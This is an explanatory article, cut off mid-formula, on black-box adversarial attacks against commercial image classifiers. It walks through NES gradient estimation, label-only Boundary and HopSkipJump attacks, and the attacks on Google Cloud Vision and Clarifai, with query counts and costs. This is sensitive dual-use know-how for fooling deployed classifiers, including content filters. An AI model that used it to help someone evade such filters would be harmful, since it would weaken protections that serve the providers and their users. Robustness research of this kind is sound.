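# Black-box attacks on commercial image classifiers with few queries or only labels

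## What does an attacker of a commercial image classifier get to see?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one or more labels for what it shows, such as "panda" or "skiing". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. Companies such as Google and Clarifai sell access to their classifiers over the internet. A customer sends an image and gets an answer back, while the network stays on the company's servers.

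The difficulty of attacking a commercial image classifier depends mostly on how much information the service returns to its customers. Two papers in 2018 showed that a customer who cannot see inside the network can still find slightly altered images that it mislabels. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked Google Cloud Vision, Google's image-labelling service, using the handful of scores it returned. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018) attacked two Clarifai models using only the final label.

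### Images, labels and scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Inception-v3, a network researchers often use as a test target, takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one image is 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

The network uses these numbers to compute a confidence score for each class. Inception-v3 has 1,000 classes, taken from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Its scores add up to 1, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a photograph of a bagel. The network gave "bagel" 97.0%, "guillotine" 1.15% and "pretzel" 0.07%, with smaller amounts for the rest. An ordinary user needs only the label, but the small scores are more useful to an attacker because they change when the image changes, even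 while the label stays the same.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows two pictures of a panda that look the same to a person, but the network labels the original correctly and the altered one incorrectly. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could change a network's prediction at will by making an imperceptible change to a test image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy describe the change as small but deliberately worst-case, rather than random noise, and report that networks often give the wrong answer with high confidence.

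"Slightly" needs a measure, and the 2018 papers use different ones. Ilyas and colleagues set a perturbation bound, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the condition is

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| < ε, taken over all pixel values i.

Mathematicians call this maximum the ℓ∞ distance. With ε = 0.05, each value may change by at most a twentieth of its range, or about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, but all the values may change by that much at once.

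Brendel and colleagues measure the ℓ2 distance instead. This is the ordinary straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of pixel values:

√( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² ).

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances can rank the same changes in opposite order. Changing all 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 image by 0.05 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 but an ℓ2 distance of about 26, while changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both. A result under one measure therefore does not convert directly into a result under the other. Neither measure reliably reflects what a person would notice, and Chen and colleagues call the choice of the best measure an open question.

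Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label, chosen in advance. Chen and colleagues' target for the bagel was "grand piano", a class that started with a score of 0.0006%. On a network with 1,000 classes, an untargeted attacker has 999 acceptable outcomes and a targeted attacker has one. With only two classes, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong label.

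### Four levels of access

An attacker is best placed with white-box access, meaning a complete copy of the network. The attacker can then compute the gradient, which measures how fast the score of a given class rises or falls as each pixel value changes, and adjust each value slightly in the direction that pushes the classifier toward a wrong answer. The fast method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs only one gradient calculation. Companies that sell classifications rarely hand out the network, so white-box attacks serve mainly as a worst-case test, as NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its guide to attacks on machine learning.

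An attacker who can't see inside the model has black-box access and must learn from queries. A query is one image sent to the classifier and the answer that comes back. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted the answers into scores for every class, scores for the top few classes, or the label alone. Ilyas and colleagues gave a commercial example of each in 2018.

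An attacker who sees the scores for all classes can alter the image slightly, measure how any class's score changes, and estimate a gradient from the differences. Clarifai's detector for adult content revealed all the scores, because it sorted images into two classes and returned the probability that an image was "not safe for work", which also determines the probability of the other class.

Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only a varying number of top labels, up to ten, out of several thousand. The scores did not add up to 1, and Google published no full list of the labels. Ilyas and colleagues call this the partial-information setting. It makes targeted attacks particularly difficult, because an attacker who wants a photograph of skiers labelled "dog" cannot see the score for "dog" unless it is among the labels returned.

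Google Photos, which tags the pictures users upload, showed labels in order but without scores. In the strictest version of this setting, the attacker sees only the top label. Almost every small change to an image then leaves that label unchanged. The label changes only at the decision boundary, the set of images at which the classifier switches from one label to another, and a typical photograph does not lie on it.

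Attacks that use returned scores go by the name score-based. Those that use only the label are decision-based, or equivalently label-only or hard-label.

Researchers disagree about which level of access matters most in practice. Brendel and colleagues argue that real applications, such as self-driving cars, rarely expose scores. Suya and colleagues consider access to the top few scores the most likely case for attacks on deployed classifiers, and were surprised to find only one attack designed for it, by Ilyas and colleagues. The two views concern different targets. The maker of a car or a photo app has no reason to reveal its classifier's scores, whereas a company selling classifications commonly includes them in the product. Both 2018 vendors have continued to do so. Google Cloud's documentation lists a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each label, with ten results by default, and Clarifai's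 *NSFW Recognition* page, last updated in April 2024, describes the output as a probability distribution over the detector's labels.

### Transfer attacks

Before 2018 an outsider had two main ways to attack a large classifier. One was a transfer attack, which involves almost no contact with the target. The attacker computes adversarial examples on their own network, with full access to its gradient, and hopes that they also work on the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that images altered to mislead one network often mislead others, including networks that have a different number of layers or were trained on different pictures.

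Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested how well adversarial images built on one network fool others. They took 100 ImageNet photographs that five public networks all labelled correctly, and picked for each a target label far from the truth. Untargeted examples transferred well between the networks, but when the team built targeted examples on one network, no other network gave the chosen label to more than 4% of them. The team then built each targeted image against four networks at once, reasoning that an image that misleads four networks will probably mislead a fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46% of the images, depending on which network was left out.

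They also sent their images to Clarifai without knowing anything about its network or training data. Clarifai returned labels irrelevant to the true content for 76% of the targeted examples built on several networks, but labels close to the target for only 18%. For examples built on a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%. In one success, Clarifai labeled a pug with the target "sea lion" as "sea seal" and "ocean". Because Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, the team had to judge by eye which ones were close to the target, so the 18% is less reliable than it looks.

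The changes were also fairly large. In the images built on several networks, the root-mean-square change per pixel value was about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some values must have changed by more than twice the 0.05 that Ilyas and colleagues later allowed in their main experiments.

Whether 18% is a poor result depends on what the attacker wants. It is enough for someone who has a hundred pictures and needs any one of them to pass as something else, but someone who needs a particular picture to get a particular label will probably fail, and can't learn from the failure without queries.

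Some attackers use queries for a transfer attack. They send pictures to the target and train a substitute network on the labels it returns. Chen and colleagues compared this approach with their own direct attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small photographs. Targeted attacks through the substitute succeeded 11.5% of the time at best, against 96.8% for the direct attack. The substitute had the same design as the target, an advantage an outsider would not normally have. For ImageNet, they judged the method impractical because the substitute would have to be about as capable as Inception-v3 itself.

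### Estimating the gradient pixel by pixel

The direct attack by Chen and colleagues is the other early route. It needs no substitute, only scores. To learn how pixel value i affects a quantity f computed from the scores, the attacker sends two copies of the image, one with that value raised by a tiny amount h and one with it lowered by h. The difference gives the slope:

gᵢ ≈ [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h,

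where eᵢ stands for a change to value i and to nothing else. Repeating this for every value yields the whole gradient, and from there the attack can proceed much as it would with white-box access.

The drawback is that one gradient takes two queries for each of 268,203 values, or 536,406 queries in total. A targeted attack can need hundreds of gradients in succession, and one hundred would take nearly 54 million queries.

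Chen and colleagues' method, ZOO, uses fewer queries per step by estimating the slope for only 128 values at a time and updating those before moving on. It also searches first for a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 pixels, which it enlarges to cover the image, leaving 3,072 values to adjust rather than 268,203. For harder images, it moves to finer patterns and concentrates on the regions where changes have so far had the most effect. With a limit of 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries per image at two queries per value, the untargeted version succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs.

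ZOO took much longer to make Inception-v3 classify the bagel as a grand piano. It first succeeded at step 15,227, after roughly 3.9 million queries. Chen and colleagues could make that many queries because they ran the model on their own machine, where each one takes a fraction of a second.

### Queries as the scarce resource

Each query to a commercial service costs money. Ilyas and colleagues report that in 2018 Clarifai charged $2.40 or more per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400. At the same rate, attacking one image would have cost about $900 at ZOO's limit for an untargeted attack, and more than $9,000 for the grand piano. A single pixel-by-pixel gradient would have cost nearly $1,300, and a hundred of them around $129,000. Providers have since changed their prices and limits.

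Queries also take time. Chen and colleagues say one evaluation of Inception-v3 takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. Even at ten milliseconds each, 536,406 evaluations run one after another take about an hour and a half. A remote service adds network delay and usually a rate limit, which caps how many images a customer may send in a given period. At a limit of ten images a second, a million queries take 28 hours. Suya and colleagues add that an attacker may want to keep the number of queries low to avoid raising suspicion, since few honest customers send hundreds of thousands of near-identical pictures.

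An attacker of a classifier that runs on someone else's servers has a query budget, which is the largest number of queries they can afford or the provider allows. But a company may ship its classifier in encrypted form inside a device that the customer owns, and the customer can query that classifier without limit. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that earlier methods needed on the order of millions of queries for a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier. They tried to reduce this number by randomly shifting all the pixel values at once instead of testing them one by one.

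## How can an attack work from a few returned scores?

A classifier computes each score from all the pixel values, so an attacker can learn something about every value by adding a random pattern to the whole image and observing how a score changes. One such measurement provides very little information. Natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for improving a quantity without computing its gradient, estimates the gradient by combining many measurements. Ilyas and colleagues used it to attack image classifiers.

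### Estimating the gradient from random shifts

Write P(y|x) for the score that the classifier gives label y on image x. The attacker draws a random pattern u, which has one number for each pixel value, from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then send two images, x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small number that sets the size of the shift. After n such pairs, or 2n queries, the estimate is

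g = (1 / 2nσ) Σ [ P(y|x + σu) − P(y|x − σu) ] u,

with the sum taken over the n patterns. A pattern that raises the score when added and lowers it when subtracted counts positively. One that does the reverse counts negatively, and one that makes no difference drops out.

The formula comes from the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the average score over randomly shifted copies of the image:

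S(x) = E[ P(y|x + σu) ],

where E means the average over all random patterns. The probability density of landing on a particular shifted image z is proportional to exp(−|z − x|² / 2σ²). If the attacker moves x, the score at z stays the same and only this density changes. Its rate of change is the density itself times (z − x)/σ², and since z = x + σu, that factor equals u/σ. The gradient of the smoothed score is therefore

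∇S(x) = (1/σ) E[ P(y|x + σu) u ].

The right-hand side contains only returned scores and patterns the attacker chose, so the attacker can estimate it without knowing anything about the network. Because u and −u are equally likely, −(1/σ) E[ P(y|x − σu) u ] has the same value. Averaging the two expressions gives the formula for g. On average, g equals the gradient of the smoothed score. It only approximates the gradient of the unsmoothed score at x, but the difference shrinks as σ does, and Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001.

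Mirrored pairs make the estimate much less noisy because subtracting the mirrored score cancels P(y|x)·u/σ, which would otherwise appear in each term. This part contains no information about the slope and would average out only over a great many patterns. With a score of 0.10 and σ = 0.001, it is 100 times u.

An image with only two pixel values shows the arithmetic. Let a and b be the changes to the two values, and suppose the target label's score is 0.10 + 0.4a − 0.2b. The true gradient is (0.4, −0.2), but the attacker does not know this. With σ = 0.1 and the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), four queries give these results:

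| Pattern u | Score at x + σu | Score at x − σu | Difference times u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.12 | 0.08 | (0.04, 0.04) |
| (1, −1) | 0.16 | 0.04 | (0.12, −0.12) |

The last column adds up to (0.16, −0.08). Dividing by 2nσ = 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 gives (0.4, −0.2), the true gradient.

The estimate is exact because the score changes linearly and the two patterns are perpendicular. Testing the values one by one would also have taken four queries, but NES saves queries when the attacker stops early. After the first pair alone, the estimate would be (0.2, 0.2), which has the wrong sign for b, but raising both values by 0.01 would still increase the score by 0.002.

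On Inception-v3, Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 queries to estimate a gradient over 268,203 pixel values. They tested 25 random patterns, each added to the image and subtracted from it. Random patterns of that length are almost perpendicular, so their measurements overlap little, but 25 of them capture very little of the gradient. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about 0.01, where 1 would mean perfect alignment and 0 none.

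In *Prior Convictions* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested how rough a gradient estimate can be and still mislead a classifier. They kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and chose the other signs at random, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. A single step of 0.05 per value in that direction caused errors on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

An estimate from 25 patterns is far rougher than this, with only slightly more than half its signs right, so the attack needs many steps. The random errors differ at each step and largely cancel, while the small correct part accumulates. This works only if the true gradient changes slowly along the way. Ilyas and colleagues found that it does, with a cosine of about 0.9 between successive gradients.

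NES provably comes close to the best possible gradient estimate for a given number of queries if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. To save many more queries, the attacker would need prior knowledge, for instance that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.

### Moving towards the target label

Once the attacker has an estimate, they change the image with a projected gradient step:

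x_new = clip( x + η · sign(g), x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε ).

Here x₀ is the original image, x the current version and η the step size, which Ilyas and colleagues set to 0.01. Each pixel value moves up by 0.01 if the estimate for it is positive and down by 0.01 if it is negative. If a value is then more than ε from its original, the clip moves it back to the edge of the allowed range. With ε = 0.05, a value that started at 0.40 can rise to 0.45 in five steps. A sixth step would take it to 0.46, and the clip would put it back at 0.45.

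The attacker then estimates a new gradient at the changed image and repeats the process until the target becomes the top label or the query budget runs out. Each step also reuses part of the earlier estimates, a technique called momentum, which helps average out their errors.

### Working from a short list of labels

This procedure needs the target's score from the first query. For the photograph of skiers, the service returns no score for "dog". Tiny random shifts will not add "dog" to the returned list, so the attacker has no score differences from which to estimate a gradient.

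Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting with a picture of a dog and gradually turning it into the picture of the skiers, while keeping "dog" in the list. Their partial-information attack works as follows:

1. The attacker finds a picture that the service already gives the target label. They clip its pixel values to within 0.5 of the original image, which is the picture they want to end up with.
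2. They use NES to estimate the gradient of the target's score at the current image.
3. They take a step that should raise this score, and clip the result to the current distance limit.
4. They check whether the target is still in the returned list. If it has dropped out, they go back, halve the step and try again.
5. If even the smallest step fails, they keep the previous image, loosen the distance limit a little and tighten it more gradually from then on.
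6. If the step succeeds, they tighten the limit, at first by 0.001, and return to step 2. They stop when the image is within ε of the original and the target is the top label.

Tightening the limit makes the picture look more like the skiers but tends to lower the score for "dog", which the gradient steps then raise again. The attacker never accepts an image that drops the target from the returned list, so they always have a score to use. If the service returns only one label, the target must stay in first place throughout.

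The gradual tightening increases the number of queries this attack needs. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 in reductions of 0.001 takes at least 450 rounds. At 50 queries per gradient, that is 22,500 queries even if every step succeeds on the first attempt. Ilyas and colleagues also adapted the procedure to services that return no scores, but that version needs many more queries.

### Results on Inception-v3

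Ilyas and colleagues tested both attacks on their own copy of Inception-v3, using only the outputs an attacker would see. They picked 1,000 ImageNet test images at random, gave each a random target label and set ε to 0.05.

With all the scores available, the attack produced the target label for 99.2% of the images, using a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps at 50 queries per gradient. That median is about 2% of the 536,406 queries needed for a single pixel-by-pixel gradient. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 11,550 queries would have cost about $28, and at ten images a second they would have taken around 20 minutes.

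When the classifier returned only the top label and its score, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of the images, with a median of 49,624 queries. That many queries cost about $119 and take 83 minutes at the same rate. Hiding the other scores made the attack about four times as expensive but prevented few successes.

Some images need many more queries than the median. In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) ran an earlier version of the all-scores test and reported the same success rate with a mean of 24,780 queries, more than twice the later median. The limit was a million queries per image, so a few difficult images could raise the mean considerably.

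The 2017 paper also includes a test on CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time with a mean of 4,910 queries. An Inception-v3 image has 87 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, but the attack needed only about five times as many queries. The comparison is loose because the networks and the number of classes also differed, but it suggests that the number of queries NES needs rises much more slowly with image size than the number needed to test every pixel value.

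The attack needs far more queries if the altered image must still work when rotated. Ilyas and colleagues tried to alter ten images so that they would still get the target label after a random rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction, and allowed a larger ε of 0.1. On average, the altered images got the target label in 95.7% of random rotations, but each took 3.78 million queries to make, about 150 times the mean for an image that only had to work upright.

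Untargeted attacks need far fewer queries. With ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, Ilyas and colleagues reported in *Prior Convictions* that NES succeeded on 77.8% of images, using an average of 1,735 queries when it worked. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports a separate run with the same limits, in which NES succeeded on 80.3% of images with a mean of 1,660 queries and a median of 900. Because the two results are similar, the low query counts are probably not peculiar to the original experiment.

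### How large is the saving?

Ilyas and colleagues said their attack needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than ZOO, the pixel-by-pixel attack of Chen and colleagues. Their university used the upper figure in the title of its announcement, MIT CSAIL's *Fooling Google's image-recognition AI 1000x faster*. But Ilyas and colleagues did not compare the two attacks directly because, they explained, ZOO measures changes by ℓ2 distance rather than ℓ∞ distance and runs for a fixed number of steps.

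The published query counts are a poor guide to how much NES saves over ZOO, because part of the apparent saving may come from NES having an easier task. ZOO needed about 3.9 million queries to get the bagel classified as a grand piano, roughly 340 times the NES median. But Chen and colleagues had chosen the bagel because their untargeted attack had already failed on it, so it was harder than a typical image. ZOO also tries to keep the total change small. Its final bagel was at an ℓ2 distance of 3.4 from the original, whereas the NES limit of ε = 0.05 permits a distance of up to 26.

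Tu, Ting and colleagues (*AutoZOOM*, 2018) compared random patterns with single pixel values in a better-matched test. They ran targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images, with both methods searching for a coarse pattern of about 3,000 values. ZOO succeeded on 76% of the images and needed a mean of 2.2 million queries. Their random-pattern method succeeded on all 50 with a mean of about 14,200, 156 times fewer. The ratio was almost the same when they counted the queries needed to reach an equally small change. However, their method is not NES, and it found no adversarial examples within 200,000 queries when applied to full-size patterns.

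*GenAttack* (2018) provides another indirect comparison, using a search method that does not estimate gradients. At the same ε of 0.05, the method needed a median of 11,081 queries for a targeted attack on Inception-v3, close to the figure for NES, and was about 237 times more efficient than ZOO.

*On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) compares a new method with ZOO and the NES attack on the same 100 ImageNet images. The new method used fewer queries than either. It used 99.2% fewer than ZOO in targeted attacks and 94.3% fewer in untargeted ones, which are reductions by factors of about 125 and 18. NES must therefore have reduced queries relative to ZOO by smaller factors in this test.

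The evidence therefore supports a roughly hundredfold saving in queries for targeted attacks, and probably a much smaller one for untargeted attacks. None of these tests supports a thousandfold saving, which would require ZOO to use about 11.5 million queries on a typical image. Tu and colleagues measured a mean of 2.2 million.

### The attack on Google Cloud Vision

The Inception-v3 tests simulated a restricted service, whereas Google Cloud Vision was a real one. Google did not publish the service's label set, so an attacker had to send images to find out which labels could be targeted. The lists of labels it returned also varied in length, so a target could drop out of them unpredictably.

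The scores seemed to Ilyas and colleagues to be neither probabilities nor the raw values from which networks usually compute probabilities. An attacker can still use the scores without knowing what they mean, as long as the score for "dog" rises when the image becomes more dog-like by the classifier's measure.

The team started with a photograph of skiers, for which Google's labels included "skiing" and "ski" but not "dog". The team then took a photograph that Google did label "dog" and used the partial-information attack to alter it until it looked like the photograph of the skiers. Google labelled the result "dog" at 91%, "dog like mammal" at 87% and "snow" at 84%, followed by "arctic", "winter", "ice", "fun", "freezing" and "glacial landform". Several of these nine labels still fitted the snowy setting, but none referred to skiing.

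This targeted attack succeeded against a commercial classifier whose workings the team could not see. In *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), LabSix, the student group behind the work, offered both images for download and invited readers to try them in Google's public demo.

It is much weaker evidence of how reliably the attack works. The paper shows one targeted image, and Ilyas and colleagues do not say how many others they tried or how many failed. They also set ε to 0.1, twice the bound they used in the main ImageNet tests.

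Neither the 2017 and 2018 papers nor the announcements by LabSix and MIT CSAIL report how many queries the Google attack took. The median of 49,624 queries on Inception-v3 can't be used as an estimate because the conditions differed. The looser bound should have made the Google attack easier, while the unfamiliar scores and the changing list probably made it harder. The file format may also matter, because a shift of 0.001 in an ordinary image file is about a quarter of one of the 255 steps, so rounding would erase most of the random pattern. An attacker uploading such files would need larger shifts than the team used on Inception-v3.

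The 2017 paper contains a second example, which the 2018 version leaves out. The original picture showed a rifle, and Google's labels for it included "weapon" and "firearm". This time Ilyas and colleagues ran an untargeted attack. They lowered the highest score among all labels close in meaning to "gun", so that swapping one label for a near-synonym would not count as a success. With ε = 0.1 again, they produced a picture for which Google no longer returned the original class. They did not give a query count for this example either.

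IEEE Spectrum's *Hacked Dog Pics Can Play Tricks on Computer Vision AI* went beyond these two pictures, reporting that the method could readily make Google's service misclassify "all sorts of objects". It also reported the group's view that Amazon's and Clarifai's services could be vulnerable. This was reasonable, since the attack uses nothing specific to Google, but the team had not tested it on either service.

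## How can an attack work from the label alone?

If a service returns only a label, the NES attack has nothing to measure, because its tiny shifts almost never change the top label of an ordinary photograph. The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel and colleagues, instead starts from an image that already has a wrong label, however different it looks from the original, and brings it closer to the original in small steps.

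### Walking along the boundary

The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker finds a starting image. For an untargeted attack, they fill an image with random pixel values and draw again if the classifier happens to give it the original's label. For a targeted attack, they take any picture that the classifier gives the target label.
2. They add a small random pattern and adjust the result so that it is exactly as far from the original as before. This is the sideways step.
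3. They query the classifier. If the label is no longer wrong (or no longer the target), they discard the step and try another pattern.
4. If the label is still wrong, they move the image slightly towards the original and query again.
5. They keep the new image only if its label is still wrong. Otherwise they go back to the image they had before the sideways step.

Without the sideways steps, the image would move straight towards the original and stop at the decision boundary. That point is rarely the part of the boundary closest to the original. The sideways steps let the image drift along the boundary to places where it can move closer.

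The attack adjusts the length of both steps as it goes. Over a short distance the boundary is almost flat, so a random sideways step from a point on it is about equally likely to land on either side. If about half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, the attacker lengthens them. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much over that distance, and the attacker shortens the steps. The attacker also lengthens the step towards the original when it succeeds often and shortens it when it usually fails. According to Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, the manual for the standard implementation, both steps start at 1% of the current distance, and each adjustment multiplies or divides them by 1.5.

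If each accepted step shortens the distance by 1%, the distance after k accepted steps is 0.99ᵏ times the starting distance. Cutting it a hundredfold takes ln(0.01) / ln(0.99), or about 458 accepted steps. If one proposal in four is accepted, the attacker needs about 1,830 proposals. Each proposal takes one query after the sideways step and a second if it passes that test. If half pass each test, the average is 1.5 queries per proposal, or about 2,750 in total.

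Real attacks take much longer because the inward steps shrink below 1%. At the boundary point closest to the original, the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle, and a short sideways step makes almost no room for a move inwards. The attack has to keep shrinking its inward step as the image approaches that point. Halving the distance takes 69 accepted steps at 1% each, but about 6,900 at 0.01%. The search ends when the inward step is practically zero.

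### Results on ImageNet networks

Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with three white-box attacks on 250 ImageNet images. These were the fast method of Goodfellow and colleagues; DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps to its nearest part; and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which refines an image over thousands of gradient steps. The table gives the median squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of pixel values, in units of 10⁻⁷, for untargeted attacks on three public networks.

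| Attack | Access | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method | Gradient | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Gradient | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| DeepFool | Gradient | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Boundary Attack | Label only | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ lies between DeepFool's 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ and Carlini and Wagner's 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. These are squared distances, so its typical change was only about 15% larger than DeepFool's. The team ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with its default settings, so a tuned version might have done better. The result also depended little on the random start. Ten runs on the same image ended at essentially two different solutions, at similar distances from the original.

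The Boundary Attack needs many queries because it uses only the model's labels. On ResNet-50, it took an average of 1.2 million forward passes per image over 20 images, and each forward pass is one query. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which also uses gradients, needed 16,000 forward passes and as many gradient calculations. DeepFool needed about 7 forward passes and 37 gradient calculations. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 1.2 million queries would have cost about $2,900, and at ten images a second they would have taken 33 hours.

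An attacker can usually stop long before that. In one targeted attack, Brendel and colleagues started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved it towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After around 10,000 queries, people could clearly recognise a cat and saw no trace of the dog, but the network still labelled the picture "Dalmatian". The remaining queries shrink a change that is already hard to notice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final root-mean-square change for ResNet-50 is 0.0003 per pixel value, less than a tenth of one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Saving the picture as such a file would erase most of that change. These later queries therefore matter more to a researcher measuring how close the boundary lies than to someone uploading pictures to a service.

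Targeted attacks again produced images farther from the original. On VGG-19 the median squared distance was 9.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 34 times the untargeted figure. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ on the same task.

### Defensive distillation

An attack that ignores gradients also gets past defences that merely hide them. The best-known example is defensive distillation, which changes how a network turns its internal values into scores. A network first computes a raw value z for each class and then converts these values with the formula

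scoreᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is a number called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the scores more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's scores at that temperature, and then puts the second network into service with T set back to 1.

Suppose there are two classes, the training temperature is 20 and the raw values for an image differ by 40. During training, the higher score is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. After deployment, it is 1 / (1 + exp(−40)), which differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A computer using standard precision rounds this to exactly 1, and the score stays at 1 when the image changes slightly. The gradient an attacker computes from it is therefore zero.

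In early tests, this reduced the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner restored it to almost 100% by computing gradients from the raw values instead of the scores, which required white-box access. An attacker who sees only labels does not need this workaround, because dividing all the raw values by the same temperature never changes which one is largest, so the label and the decision boundary stay the same.

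Brendel and colleagues confirmed this on two small networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The fast method failed on both distilled networks. The Boundary Attack's median squared distance rose only from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³ on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it more than doubled, from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, an increase of about 50% in ℓ2 distance. Distillation may have given the CIFAR-10 network some protection, but the altered images were still very close to the originals.

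### The attack on Clarifai

Brendel and colleagues tested their attack on two commercial Clarifai models. One recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Both could name several brands or people in a picture, each with a confidence score, but the team gave the attack only the highest-scoring name, without its score.

The researchers selected photographs with a clearly visible brand name or face, cropped them to squares and shrank them to 100 × 100 pixels. After checking that Clarifai identified each picture correctly, they ran an untargeted attack, which succeeded if Clarifai named a different brand or person, or none at all.

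The paper shows five successful examples for each model. For some pictures, including ones with the Shell and SAP logos, the squared distance per pixel value was around 10⁻⁷, as on the ImageNet networks. At this image size, that is equivalent to changing about 200 of the 30,000 pixel values by one step out of 255. Most pictures needed far larger changes, with squared distances between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², or root-mean-square changes of roughly 8 to 25 steps. That is 60 to 190 times the typical change on VGG-19. Some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise, but most still looked almost identical to the originals.

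Brendel and colleagues concluded that Clarifai's models were harder to attack than ImageNet networks. They may be right, but they did not report how many queries they used. An attack that stops early leaves a larger change in the picture, so we can't tell from the figures alone whether the models were more robust or the searches were shorter. The paper also doesn't report how many pictures the team tried or how often the attack succeeded. The tests do establish that label-only attacks can work on a commercial classifier.

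### Turning labels into a score

In the same year, Ilyas and colleagues instead built a substitute for the missing score and reused their partial-information attack, which starts from a picture of the target class. To score an image, they add slight random noise to many copies of it and count how many still get the target label. They explain in their announcement of the method that the more securely an image belongs to the target class, the more of its noisy copies will too. If the service returns a ranked list of labels, the score also depends on how high the target appears in each list.

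In their experiments, the noise changed each pixel value by at most 0.001, and each score came from 50 noisy copies of the image. If the service labels 30 of the 50 copies "dog", the stand-in score is 0.60. Changing the image slightly might raise the count to 33 and the score to 0.66. The attacker can apply NES to these scores as if the service had returned them.

The substitute score is imprecise because it relies on only 50 copies. When the true share is one half, the measured share has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so chance alone can produce a difference like the one between 30 and 33 copies. The score also stops being informative away from the boundary, where all 50 copies get the same label. Moving the image steadily towards the original helps because it keeps pushing the image back to the edge of the target class.

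The method also needs many queries. Each gradient estimate uses 50 scores, and each score takes 50 queries, so one gradient takes 2,500 queries. On Inception-v3, with ε = 0.05, the attack produced the target label for 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. That is about 1,080 gradients, and 54 times the median for the attack that sees the top label's score. At Clarifai's 2018 price, that many queries would have cost about $6,500 per image. Ilyas and colleagues give a limit of one million queries for their all-scores test, but it cannot have applied here because the median was higher. They do not state the limit they used instead.

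In *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2019) criticised both 2018 methods for needing many queries and having no guarantee that the search converges.

### Learning from rejected steps

The Boundary Attack makes very little use of a failed step. It discards the image and draws a new random pattern, even though the failure shows that the discarded one led across the boundary. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues reduced this waste by using smooth noise and gradients from a substitute network to choose better patterns. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, kept the patterns random but used both failures and successes to work out which way the boundary faces.

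Each round of HopSkipJump has three parts. The attacker first finds the boundary by binary search: they query the image halfway between the current one and the original, keep the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeat. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, about 26 queries locate the boundary to the precision the attack needs. They then add B small random patterns u to the image at the boundary, each scaled by a small number δ, and compute

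v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu) u,

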